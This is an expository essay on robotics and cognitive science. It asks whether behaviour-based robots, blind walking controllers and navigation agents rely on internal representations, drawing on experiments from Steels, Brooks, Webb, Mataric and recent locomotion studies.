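- *Forward movement* brings the motors back to a default speed whenever they depart from it.
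- *Touch avoidance* slows the left or right motor when a bumper switch closes.
- *Infrared avoidance* changes the motor speeds according to how much of the robot's own infrared light comes back from nearby surfaces.
- *Light orientation* speeds up one motor and slows the other until both light sensors receive the same amount of light.
- *Charging* keeps the robot still while a rod on its top is in contact with the charger, until the robot's battery is full or the station is empty.

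All five run at the same time, and nothing coordinates them except their combined effect on the motors. When the robot docks at its charging station, forward movement and light orientation together bring it close, but the lamplight is too diffuse to guide it in, so it usually hits the side. Touch avoidance then pushes it away, and light orientation pulls it back at a slightly different angle. After one or two attempts, the robot normally ends up inside. The program contains no plan for docking and no description of the charger's shape.

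At this point the robots had no reason to leave the charger, so Steels and McFarland added competitors, black boxes containing lamps that drew on the same limited energy supply as the charging station. When a robot pushed against a box, the lamp inside dimmed, which left more energy for the station. To do this, the robots needed only one new behaviour, steering towards the infrared light that the boxes gave off.

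A robot approaching a box zigzags as it corrects its course, bumps into the box and backs off because of touch avoidance. The infrared light is still there, so the robot turns back and bumps into the box again. It keeps doing this until the light fades, then moves away in a random direction. No module in the program encodes pushing, boxes or winning, although an observer would say that the robot is attacking the box and stops when it has won.

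The robots then had to divide their time between working and recharging. Steels and McFarland gave them motivational variables for this, including one called charging-motivation, which rises as the battery runs down. It makes the robot respond more strongly to visible light. A simple way to write this is

v<sub>R</sub> − v<sub>L</sub> = g · m(E) · (L<sub>left</sub> − L<sub>right</sub>)

The left side of the equation is the difference in speed between the right and left motors. L<sub>left</sub> and L<sub>right</sub> are the readings of the two light sensors, g is a constant, and m(E) is the motivation, which depends on the remaining energy E. When the battery is full, m is small and the robot barely turns towards the charger's lamp, but when the battery is low, the same difference in light makes it turn sharply. Because the motivation adjusts the strength of a behaviour and does not select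 one action over all others, a robot on its way to the charger may still push a box that it passes.

In another experiment, the robots learned how hard to work. Each had a work parameter that affected how readily it approached the boxes. A robot lowered the parameter slightly for the next cycle if its battery was full and the station still had energy left, and raised it if it could not get enough energy. A single robot gradually adjusted to its surroundings this way.

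Steels expected two robots in the arena to share the work equally, and sometimes they did. In other runs, one robot did twice as much as the other. Steels explains that if robot A happens to work a little less, robot B finds less energy in the station and works more. This leaves more energy for A, which then works even less. The learning rule cannot correct the imbalance, because each robot responds to how much energy is in the station and not to which robot supplied it. If the pair needs 12 pushes per cycle, a split of 4 and 8 works as well as 6 and 6. The imbalance has a limit, because if B became too overworked to survive, A would run out of energy as well.

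### Is the motivation variable a representation?

Charging-motivation carries information about the battery. The robot's designers included it to track the battery, and other parts of the program use it, so it satisfies Bechtel's definition. Its value also rises as the battery's energy falls, which makes it a structural analogue in one dimension. One could test whether the robot uses it by holding it at its full-battery value while the battery drained. If it does, the robot should ignore the charger until it runs out of power.

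This would not convince Ramsey, who could describe the variable as a relay between a battery gauge and a steering circuit. The variable also fails the stand-in test, since the battery is inside the robot and the robot can measure it at any time. It does better on Ward's proposal for states that direct action, because it leads to recharging through whatever movements the robot's position requires. But most of the guidance comes from the lamp, and if it were switched off, a robot with high charging-motivation could not determine which way to go.

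The work parameter is a better candidate for an internal representation. It persists from one cycle to the next and depends on how much energy was available in earlier cycles, which no current sensor reading reveals. When the two robots settle into an unequal division of work, B's high setting reflects a shortage that A's idleness causes. One could reply that the parameter is only a well-adjusted setting, like the volume on a radio that someone has turned up because the street is noisy. Either way, the parameter is a single number that the robot cannot combine with anything to form a statement, so it does not undermine Steels's claim about symbols.

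### Webb's cricket robot

In the mid-1990s the roboticist Barbara Webb built a robot to test how a female cricket finds a singing male. The female has to pick out the song of her own species and then walk towards it. An engineer might write two programs for this, one to compare each sound with a stored pattern of the right song and another to locate the sound.

A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and through the tube from the other side of the body. At the pitch of the species' own song, the two waves reinforce each other at the ear nearer the singer and partly cancel at the other, which makes the difference between the ears large enough to steer by. At other pitches, the waves don't combine this way and the difference mostly disappears, so the cricket recognises the song largely through the shape of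 its body.

In Webb's model, a nerve cell on each side of the cricket fires at the start of each syllable, and the cricket turns towards the side that fires first. The cells need a short gap between syllables to recover, so a song whose syllables run together gives few clear signals to turn. Webb's robot had two microphones and a circuit that delayed and combined their signals, as the tube between a cricket's ears does. It found its way to a loudspeaker playing a suitable song and did worse when the rhythm was wrong. When two loudspeakers played at once, it tended to go to one of them as if it had chosen, although no part of it compared the two sounds.

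The mechanism uses a tube in the cricket's body, but the robot had an electronic circuit in its place, so the robot shows only that the mechanism is sufficient. The robot does not need to match what it hears against a stored copy of the song. However, the nerve cells are still detectors, and their firing carries information about direction. The mechanism also works only while the song keeps playing.

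### What Brooks rejected

In 1991, Brooks objected to being read as an opponent of all representation. He wrote that he rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but that there could be "representations which are partial models of the world", whose form should depend on the task. Many readers nevertheless took him to be against representations of every kind. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, quotes a standard textbook that attributes to him the view that representation and reasoning are "cumbersome, expensive, and unnecessary".

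One of Brooks's examples was Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. Pengi had an internal state for "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", whereas a traditional program would give each bee a name, such as Bee-27, and keep track of it. The chasing bee might be a different one from two minutes earlier, but that does not matter to a player who is running away. Brooks also pointed to Toto, an MIT robot that found its way using a map distributed across many small machines.

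With this clarification, Brooks comes close to Steels's cautious claim about skilled movement. Neither of them holds that skill needs no internal representation at all, but Brooks still rules out a central store of facts, symbols, and data structures that a separate program can manipulate.

Brooks and Steels remain far apart on higher cognition. Brooks's original hypothesis was about the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, and William Rapaport suggests in his course notes on the paper that this may leave room for representations in language, problem solving, reasoning and memory. Steels would have had little to dispute in that narrower claim. But in 1991 Brooks wrote that his approach could be extended "to cover the whole story", and that thought and consciousness would emerge without anybody programming them in. He conceded that nobody could yet say whether such systems would scale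 up to arbitrary complexity, and added that the same was true of symbolic AI.

### Missing comparisons and absent objects

A single robot that docks without a docking plan shows that docking does not require one. The robots therefore support Steels's cautious claim about skill quite well, at least for steering, walking and simple grasping. But Brooks's observation that models "get in the way" implies that robots do better without them, and testing that requires comparing robots with and without models.

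Brooks's comparisons are informal. He writes that Allen outperformed the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot that built a model of its surroundings, on comparable tasks and with much less computation. But the Cart used a camera and Allen used sonar, and he gives no scores. He adds, correctly, that Shakey could certainly not have done what Allen did, but Allen could not have done Shakey's task of working out which box to push into which doorway. A fair test would use the same body, sensors and task, and change only whether the robot had a central model.

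Gat's comparison of Herbert with Tooth and Rocky III, two small robots from around 1990, points the other way. Tooth and Rocky III picked up objects such as foam cups and carried them to a beacon, and they ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their upper layers guided the lower ones instead of simply overriding their output, which Gat sees as an improvement on subsumption. He admits that Herbert's task was much more ambitious, so this is not a controlled comparison either.

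The other gap is in the choice of tasks. In nearly all these demonstrations, the important object keeps affecting the sensors: the charger's lamp stays on, the box glows until the robot has finished with it, and the cricket keeps singing. But sonar pulses sometimes bounce off a smooth surface at an angle and never return, so a robot that relies only on its current readings can drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier. Gat suggests that it would do better to remember the wall. Long-range goals are harder still, and Hexmoor and Kortenkamp observe that reactive robots could not easily guide their reactions to achieve several of them.

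Brooks thought it unfair to dismiss a research programme for what it had not yet attempted, just as it would be unfair to say that elephants have no intelligence worth studying because they do not play chess. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not show that the approach would succeed at those untried tasks. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied that tasks about absent or abstract things would need concepts. Herbert's memory, for example, was limited to three seconds, so if it spotted a can across the room and somebody then stood in the way for a minute, nothing inside the robot would bring it back to that can.

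## Memory and prediction in skilled movement

Herbert managed with a three-second memory because the things it was avoiding or reaching for usually stayed within range of its sensors. Walking over rough ground is a harder test of whether skill needs internal representations. A robot's next step may depend heavily on the height of a stair it cannot sense, and the robot has only a fraction of a second to respond.

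### Two situations that feel the same

The main argument for memory in skilled movement is about hidden state: a reactive policy has to treat situations alike if they produce the same sensor readings, even when they call for different actions. Choosing at random does not help. If two such situations, A and B, are equally common and the policy takes A's action with probability p, its success rate is

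½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever the value of p.

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to "blind" legged robots, which have no cameras or other sensors for the terrain. Just before a foot lands, the robot's joint angles may be much the same whether the foot is about to meet flat ground or the edge of a stair, but the leg should respond differently in each case.

If a blind two-legged robot that normally lifts its feet 8 cm comes to stairs 10 cm high, memory can't help it with the first stair, because nothing that has happened so far distinguishes the stairs from more floor. Its foot hits the front of the stair, and the robot has to lift it again to get it onto the step. As the other foot swings forward, the robot's joint angles may look like those of ordinary walking. A robot that keeps some trace of the collision can still lift this foot 12 cm straight away,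 while a reactive robot is likely to hit the next stair too.

The argument is valid, but real skills may not fit its premises. A robot with one foot on a stair tilts and bends differently from one on flat ground, so it may be able to detect the stairs from its current posture. A single action may also suit both situations. A robot that always lifts its feet 12 cm needs no memory of the collision, though it wastes energy on flat ground. A robot with a camera can see the stairs before it reaches them. Only experiments can show how much memory a particular skill requires.

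### Acting on old information

Sensor signals also take time to arrive and be processed. If a hand is moving at 2 m/s and the delay is 100 milliseconds, the hand is 20 cm from where it was sensed. Corrections based on the old position may come too late or make the hand overshoot. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, who studied human movement, argued that such delays make it infeasible to control rapid movements by feedback alone. They proposed that the brain uses a *forward model*, which predicts the body's next state from its current state and the motor command, so the prediction is available before the feedback arrives.

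The simplest prediction is the sensed speed multiplied by the delay. This needs no memory, since it uses only the latest readings. But it goes wrong if the controller has issued new commands since those readings were taken. Suppose the arm began braking 50 milliseconds ago, at 20 m/s². The hand travelled 10 cm before the braking started and has travelled 7.5 cm since, and its speed has dropped to 1 m/s. The delayed readings are the same as they would have been without the braking, so the hand's current position and speed are now hidden state. To work them out, the controller needs some record of its recent commands and information about their effects.

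In *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (1995), the three researchers had people move a hand in the dark, while outside forces acted on it, and then estimate where it was. They compared the way people's errors changed over time with the theory of optimal state estimation. In that theory, an estimator first makes a prediction and then corrects it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed position − predicted position)

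K is larger when the senses are more reliable relative to the prediction. The researchers concluded that their results gave "direct support" for an internal model, but they inferred the model from a pattern of errors, and people might not use the estimate they report to control their movements.

Delay is also less of a problem for many robots than for people. The walking controllers described below typically issue a new command every 20 milliseconds, and movement at 2 m/s covers only 4 cm in that time. A robot can also move slowly enough for its sensor readings to stay accurate, or complete a movement without correcting it. The delay argument therefore applies mainly to fast movements that need correcting along the way.

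### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to use a probe to find out whether a blind robot's network contains information about the slope of the ground. They run the robot in a simulator, where the true slope *y* is available at every moment, and record the network's activity as a list of numbers **h**. They then freeze the network and find the weights **w** and constant *b* that make the formula

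ŷ = **w** · **h** + b

match the true slope as closely as possible. Finally, they test the formula on new terrain and score it by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average slope in the test. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

Even a high score does not show that the network uses the information, or that the information is about slope. Robots walk differently uphill, so a probe could estimate the slope from activity that only sets stride length. A more powerful probe, such as a neural network with several layers, might also compute the slope from a record of joint angles, even if the walking network never did.

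### Blind robots on steps and stairs

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) describe a blind controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that used only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures the body's motion. ANYmal trotted through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, although the controller had been trained only on rigid ground in simulation. In an underground robotics competition, the controller drove two robots through four missions of an hour each without failing.

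First, a "teacher" network learned to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with exact information about the terrain and each foot's contact with it. Then a "student" network learned to imitate the teacher using only readings of the robot's own body from the last two seconds.

Lee and colleagues trained students with memories ranging from 20 milliseconds to two seconds. The length of the memory made little difference on even slopes but mattered a lot on steps, where students with short memories failed especially often when the hind legs reached the step. The hidden-state argument predicts this, because only the front legs have met the step before then. When a steady sideways force pushed the robot for five seconds, the two-second student strayed 35.5% less than the 20-millisecond one. Even the 20-millisecond student was not purely reactive, since it also received its previous foot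 targets and a signal for each leg's position in the stride.

Lee and colleagues then froze the student and trained a decoder to reconstruct the terrain and contacts from its activity. When the left front foot hit a step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height ahead of the robot rose and became more uncertain. The decoder could also distinguish a foot's contact with a horizontal surface from contact with a vertical one. They called these results "a strong indicator" that the network builds an internal representation of its environment and uses it to make decisions.

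It is not very surprising that the decoder found terrain information, because the student had learned to match the teacher's internal code as well as its actions, and the teacher computed that code from terrain and contact data. A second analysis gives better evidence that the robot used its memory. It measured how much a small change to each past reading would alter the height of the next step. Readings from the moment of collision still had a strong influence more than a second later. So the record of the collision affected the step, possibly without the network ever estimating the shape of the ground.

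Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, obtained similar results with Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall. Their network takes in a history of sensor readings and actions. They saw no falls in a week of full-day outdoor tests. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher and faster on the next attempt, although its training had not included steps. Some units in the network were more active on flat ground than on a downward slope. But Digit also took smaller steps on the slope, so these units might have been tracking its gait rather than the ground. The researchers did not test this by altering the units.

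### The SleepWalking experiments

Pan and colleagues gave their controller a recurrent network, meaning one with connections that loop back. During training, a second branch of the network used the same internal state that produced the robot's actions to predict, one control step ahead, the robot's velocity, its sensor readings without noise, and the height of the ground at a grid of points. The researchers removed this branch before using the controller, so the robot never used its predictions to choose actions. They included the branch only to make the network retain information about the body and the terrain.

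They compared this controller with four others on the same simulated humanoid, with the same rewards and terrain. The terrain became harder as the robots improved, and the table gives the highest average terrain level each controller reached.

| Controller | Information about the past | Senses terrain | Peak terrain level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | Previous action and a gait clock only | No | 4.15 |
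| Transformer | Last 16 sets of readings | No | 4.49 |
| DreamWaQ, which feeds a separate estimate of velocity and terrain to the policy | Last 10 sets of readings, plus the current one | No | 4.82 |
| SleepWalking | Recurrent state | No | 5.54 |
| Recurrent network with a height map | Recurrent state | Yes | 5.89 |

SleepWalking's peak was 15.0% higher than that of DreamWaQ, the best of the other blind controllers, and not far below that of the controller with a height map. The feedforward network did worst but still handled fairly difficult terrain, so current posture must provide a lot of useful information. The transformer did only slightly better, which suggests that having past readings helps little unless the network also learns what to extract from them. But the controllers also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

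The team's ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system, are better controlled. They retrained the same recurrent network without the terrain predictions, without the predictions about the robot's own state, and without either. Removing both reduced the terrain level and the robot's ability to keep to its commanded speed more than removing only one did. Joint angles depend partly on the ground underfoot, so predicting the robot's own state may also teach the network about terrain. These results show that learning to predict improves walking, but they are weaker evidence about how the finished controller works, because the prediction task could have made learning easier in some other way.

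Pan and colleagues probed the last layer before the motor commands. A probe for the forward slope of the ground had an R² of 0.66, while a probe for the slope in the network's own reconstruction of the terrain had an R² of 0.93. The layer's activity therefore matched the network's estimate more closely than the actual ground. Some gap was likely because the reconstruction is computed from the network's activity, but the probed layer comes after the two branches separate, and the prediction task did not train it directly.

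The estimate can also be wrong. In one simulated climb, the true slope was about 17 degrees when the first foot hit a riser, but the reconstructed slope was about 10 degrees. Less than half a second later, the reconstructed slope had risen above 28 degrees, and it moved back towards the true value once the foot was firmly on the first step. A state that only registered the latest collision would not behave like this, so the network seems to combine evidence from several contacts into an estimate of the ground. The experiment does not show that this estimate controls the feet.

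On real stairs, a humanoid and a small four-legged robot using the SleepWalking design both bumped into the first step, lifted the leg and climbed to the top.

### Walking with little or no memory

At the other extreme is the passive walking machine, a pair of mechanical legs that can walk down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. Gravity replaces the energy lost each time a foot strikes the ground, and the lengths and weights of the legs determine the stride. In a well-designed machine, small disturbances die out. For example, if a disturbance shrinks to 60% of its size with each stride, about 8% of it remains after five strides. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite two-legged machines of this kind as examples of how much mechanics can contribute to coordinated walking.

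No part of a passive walker represents anything else. The previous stride affects the swinging leg's position and speed, but the leg is the thing being controlled, not a state that represents the leg. Passive walkers show that stable walking does not require a representation of the ground or the body. However, they cannot climb stairs, and a large enough push knocks them over.

Some motorised robots can also walk without using sensors to choose their movements. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, controlled each joint with a simple oscillator:

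q<sub>i</sub>(t) = a<sub>i</sub> sin(θ<sub>i</sub>(t) + φ<sub>i</sub>) + b<sub>i</sub>

Here q<sub>i</sub> is the target angle of joint *i*, a<sub>i</sub> sets how far it moves, b<sub>i</sub> is its middle position and φ<sub>i</sub> sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ<sub>i</sub> advances at one rate when the leg swings and another when it pushes against the ground. The formula uses no sensor readings, so the whole sequence of targets can be computed in advance. Only the low-level motor control, which moves each joint to its target, uses feedback.

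The oscillators, which had fewer than 25 adjustable numbers, drove a cat-sized robot with springy joints at 0.36 m/s. A neural network that used sensor feedback was faster in simulation, at 0.81 m/s against the oscillators' 0.55, but reached only 0.04 m/s on the real robot because its commands were too jerky. Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained both without the usual techniques for preparing a network for real hardware, so the comparison does not show that oscillators are better in general. In simulation, random pushes affected the oscillators but sensor faults did not.

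The oscillators work without sensors, but they have an internal state, which is their phase. The same is true of other very small controllers. For example, *An eight-neuron network for quadruped locomotion with hip-knee joint control* (2024) describes a rhythm generator that can produce five gaits, including a walk, a trot and a bound.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, asked which sensor signals a simulated four-legged robot needs. They measured how strongly each of nine types of signal influenced the robot's actions. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity were enough for most purposes. Policies trained on these four signals or fewer achieved about 94% to 99% of the performance of policies with all nine. When the team added two earlier sets of readings to a policy for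 getting up after a fall, current readings influenced it much more than past ones.

For trotting and bounding, however, the robot also needed a clock signal showing how far it was through each stride. Without this signal, it failed to learn a regular gait. The clock had more influence than any single type of sensor reading. The robot used these gaits on flat ground or on bumps of up to 3 cm, where it had little to remember about the terrain.

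In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) rewarded a feedforward network for moving at a target speed while using little energy. The network received only the current state of the body and the previous action. It learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s, without any programmed gait. To transfer these skills to a real robot, though, they added a module that used recent history to estimate properties of the robot and its surroundings. The real robot could then trot with two half-litre bottles of water strapped to it, a load outside the training range. A load's weight is hidden state, meaning that the robot can't sense it directly but can infer it from how its body responds to commands over time.

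### Changing the internal state

A few researchers have altered a walking controller's internal state to test whether the robot uses it. Guan and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid whose recurrent network has 3,609 units and is loosely based on a fly's nervous system. With the network unaltered, the humanoid completed 19 of 21 test walks over flat, rough, sloping and stepped ground. When they set the recurrent state to zero before every control step, the humanoid completed none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

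This shows that the controller depends on its recurrent state, but not that the state contains information about the terrain. The equation for the network suggests a more mundane explanation for at least some of the effect:

h<sub>new</sub> = (1 − α) h<sub>old</sub> + α × (response to current input and h<sub>old</sub>)

The value of α ranges from about 0.15 to 0.71, so each unit moves only part of the way to its new value at each step. If every step starts from zero, activity never builds up to its normal level. Many motor commands could then be too weak even if the network stored no useful information from earlier steps.

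The controller also had a branch for processing depth images. Guan and colleagues ran the walks with a blank image, then tried several other depth inputs at 252 recorded moments. The robot's actions did not change, and erasing the branch's own memory also had no effect. The presence of a depth branch in the network's design therefore did not mean that the controller used depth to walk.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, intervened more precisely. They trained recurrent networks to control a simulated ANYmal and found the directions in which the networks' activity varied most during walking. Plotted along these directions, the activity went round a loop once per stride. Pushing the activity forwards or backwards along the loop shifted the timing of the gait, but pushing it at right angles to the loop had almost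 no effect. In both cases the activity soon returned to normal.

The robot's stride shifted to a different point in its cycle, which is good evidence that this part of the internal state controls timing. *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (2023) similarly found that the activity of a walking network forms a stable loop and returns to it within one or two strides of a disturbance. A probe might well recover joint angles or foot contacts from such a loop, because they change with the same rhythm, but this would not make the loop a model of the terrain.

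Rush and colleagues also found that their less robust controllers kept walking when the recurrent state was set to zero, which suggests that these controllers relied mainly on current sensor readings. When none of the networks had experienced pushes in training, a feedforward network, which has no memory, recovered from sideways pushes better than two recurrent ones. After training with random pushes, the recurrent network that had learned over longer stretches of time became the most robust and could reliably recover from pushes of about three times the robot's body weight. The researchers suggest that this network's state may track accelerations that are not included in the sensor readings, but they acknowledge that this needs further tests.

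### Models of the ground and the body

Some roboticists still give walking robots an explicit map. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) turn depth-camera images into a grid of ground heights and record how uncertain each height is. As the robot moves, the software combines successive grids using an estimate of the robot's motion. A neural network then gives more weight to the parts of the map that matter for the robot's current posture and surroundings. Using this design, a four-legged and a two-legged robot crossed a wide range of difficult terrain, including some types they had not been trained on.

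The map is an internal representation by almost any definition, because its cells preserve the layout of the ground and it can keep the height of a spot the camera no longer covers. The map also shows that Brooks was too pessimistic about models in fast, physical tasks. But Zhang and colleagues note that networks acting directly on camera images have performed very agile movements on difficult courses, though these networks often do badly on unfamiliar terrain. An explicit map may therefore make a robot more versatile without being necessary for agility.

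A more detailed terrain map isn't always better. In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025), a two-legged robot that received a full 20-by-40 grid of heights did worse than one with no terrain information. Compressing the grid into a short code gave better results. This partly supports Brooks's complaint that models get in the way, at least when a learning program has to find the few useful numbers among 800. Memory can matter too. *PRIOR* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid without a history of depth images could no longer anticipate changes in the terrain, and its foot placement became unstable.

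A robot can also have a model of its own body. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that had to work out how its parts were connected. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the data, and looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, the program revised the models, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements, the program used the best model to search for a gait in simulation before the real robot tried it.

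The team then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot had no sensor for the length of its legs, so the damage was hidden state. The robot repeated the cycle, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and used that model to find a different gait that moved it forward.

The program designed the gait by running its model of the body, so a wrong model would have produced a gait suited to a different body. But other robots have recovered from damage by physically trying movements until one worked. Recovery therefore doesn't strictly require a body model, though having one is a great practical advantage, because trial and error usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts and can be slow and risky.

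### What kind of representation skill needs

Blind robots on stairs cast doubt on the claim that skilled movement never needs an internal representation. Without some trace of earlier contacts, a robot can rely only on what its posture reveals, and the robots with the shortest memories did badly on steps. The trace guides the robot's feet over a stair they have not yet touched, so it fits the idea of a representation as a stand-in. In SleepWalking, different patterns of activity also correspond to different slopes, which roughly meets Haugeland's requirement of a general scheme.

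None of the walking studies described here changed the network's estimate of the terrain and nothing else. Rush and colleagues came closest, but they shifted the timing of the stride. Blind robots may therefore climb stairs using a record of recent jolts, without ever estimating the ground. To test this, researchers could take the direction in the network's activity that a probe uses to read slope, and push the activity along it while the robot walks on flat ground. If the robot uses the estimate, it should start lifting its feet as if it were on stairs. A push of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

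Either result would be compatible with Steels's claim about skill. The oscillators' phase, the activity in SleepWalking and the heights in Zhang and colleagues' map are all graded quantities, and none of these controllers stores words or formulas that it can recombine into new expressions. The Cornell robot's body model comes closer to a symbolic representation, because it has separate parts that a program can rearrange. But the robot used that model to work out a gait before trying it, which is a form of planning, and Steels counted planning as higher cognition.

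## Finding the way with and without a map

Navigation falls between the two halves of Steels's claim. Driving along a corridor is a bodily skill, like walking, but the robot may be heading for a room that its sensors can't detect.

### How far a robot gets without a map

A robot can follow a wall by keeping it at a constant distance on one side. It can climb a gradient, a signal such as light or smell that gets stronger towards its source. It can also use landmarks as cues, as Herbert did when it turned left after going south through a doorway. In *A boy scout, Toto, and a bird* (1995), the computer scientist William Clancey took robots like these as evidence that some navigation needs no predefined map. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* describes how behaviour-based roboticists applied the same approach to a standard test of animal navigation, in which an animal has to find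 a target location in an arena again.

A simple dead end can defeat this approach. Suppose a robot steers towards a lamp that shines over a low, U-shaped wall whose open end faces the robot. The robot drives 3 metres into the U and meets the back wall, 5 metres from the lamp. To get out, it must go back until it is about 8 metres from the lamp. If its rule is to head for the lamp whenever the way is clear, it will turn round after backing off a little and hit the same wall again. A designer could add a rule for this U, but only by knowing about it in advance.

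The robot needs very little memory to escape. Bug algorithms, which Lumelsky and Stepanov introduced in 1987, combine heading for the goal with following walls. In one simple version, the robot records its distance from the goal when it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it is closer to the goal than that and the way ahead is clear. Our robot would store the number 5, follow the wall out of the pocket and round the outside, and leave the wall on the far side. The stored number doesn't describe the wall's shape, so the robot would make the same detour next time.

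### Toto

In *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, the MIT roboticist Maja Mataric (1990) gave a behaviour-based robot, Toto, something more like a map. Toto had a ring of 12 sonars and a compass. Its lowest layer was a set of reflex-like rules that together made it trace the edges of rooms and furniture. A second layer used the sonar readings and Toto's own motion to detect landmarks, such as a wall on the left or a corridor. For example, its confidence level for a corridor rose as Toto kept moving straight with a boundary on each side.

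The third layer consisted of many identical behaviours, all unassigned at first. When Toto found a new landmark, one of these behaviours became the "place" for it and formed links to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. That behaviour then became more active whenever the sonar and compass readings matched its landmark. All the behaviours checked for a match at the same time, so Toto could locate itself just as quickly when it had more landmarks.

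People chose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot. Activation then spread from the goal along the links, adding up distances as it went. Suppose Toto is at landmark A and the goal is D. One route passes B, with stretches of 3 and 5 metres, and another passes C, with stretches of 4 and 2 metres. The activation reaches A with a total of 8 metres through B and 6 through C, so Toto heads for C. In general, the distance from landmark n to the goal is

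d(n) = min<sub>m</sub> [ℓ(n, m) + d(m)]

where m ranges over the neighbours of n, ℓ(n, m) is the length of the stretch between them, and d is zero at the goal. If Toto reaches C and finds the way to D blocked, it can drop that link. The activation can now reach C only through B and A, a journey of 12 metres, and Toto turns back.

Mataric later added expectations about which landmark should come next, which let Toto recover after getting lost. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, with a marker on the robot's base drawing its path on the floor tiles.

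Toto's makers considered it behaviour-based because it had no central store of facts and no separate planner that read the map. The behaviours that made up the map also found routes, and no part of the robot ever held a complete route. Jones (2011), summarising a later paper by Mataric, explains that behaviour-based robots, unlike reactive ones, may store and modify internal states, as long as these are distributed among the behaviours.

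Critics can still reasonably call the network a map. *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019) describes a topological map as a graph of places and the paths between them. Brooks wrote that Toto "has both a map, and a sense of where it is" on the map. The network also meets most of the stricter definitions of an internal representation. Its links match the layout of the office, it guides Toto towards places out of sensor range, and Toto can detect when its expectations are wrong. Mataric's design shows that a robot can have a map without a central model, but the robot still has an internal representation.

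### Blind agents that learned to navigate

Mataric designed Toto's map, so Toto cannot show whether a robot would form one by itself. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, using simulated agents that learned by reinforcement. Each agent was a virtual cylinder 1.5 metres tall that moved through 3D scans of real buildings. At each step it could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its task was to stop within 20 centimetres of a point defined relative to its start, such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west".

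The agents had no vision, hearing or touch. At every step they received the goal's coordinates and their own exact position and heading relative to the start, so they always had the direction of the goal but no direct information about walls or furniture. The controller was a general-purpose recurrent network with no part designed for mapping. The agents were rewarded for making progress towards the goal and for reaching it.

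After about two billion training steps, the agents reached the goal on 95.1% of trips in buildings they had never encountered. Their path efficiency was 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, with failed trips counted as zero, so a successful 16-metre trip scores about 63% if the shortest route was 10 metres. An agent with a depth camera, trained on more buildings, succeeded about as often but had a path efficiency of 83.0%.

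Wijmans and colleagues also tested a Bug algorithm with an oracle that told it perfectly whether to turn left or right at each wall. It reached every goal, but with an efficiency of only 46%. Because following walls with good advice was enough to reach the goals, the blind agents' high success rate is not by itself evidence of a map. Their shorter routes are more interesting, because the blind agents had no oracle.

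The agents learned to follow walls without instruction, and they also learned to detect collisions. A probe of the network's activity could determine with 98% accuracy whether the last move had hit something, and 10 of the network's 3,072 memory values were enough for 96% accuracy. The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when they tried to go forward and their position changed less than usual.

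To find out how much the agents relied on memory, the researchers limited how many recent steps a trained agent could remember. With only the current step, it almost never reached the goal. Performance improved as the memory was lengthened to about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Because shortening a trained agent's memory puts it in a situation it did not meet in training, the team also trained agents with short memories from the start. These did better than agents whose memory was shortened after training, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the team could feasibly train, they did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

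### Transplanting a memory

The agents might have been remembering something much simpler than a map, such as their recent collisions. To test this, the researchers let one agent travel from a start S to a target T, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent at S. They had trained this second agent, which had the same design, to navigate with such a memory. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

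This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the memory because it leaves out trips on which the first agent failed and so had no completed journey to pass on. The researchers also ran controls in which the second agent received either an empty memory or one from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The real memory beat both by 13 percentage points, a better estimate of what the transplant contributed and still a large effect.

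A list of the first agent's movements could not easily explain the result, because the memory was equally useful for the journey back from T to S, and the second agent cut out many of the first agent's detours. The second agent sometimes crossed ground that the first had never touched, for example by going diagonally across a room instead of round its sides. When the first agent had taken a relatively inefficient route, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point of the first's path on the way out, and 55 centimetres on the way back.

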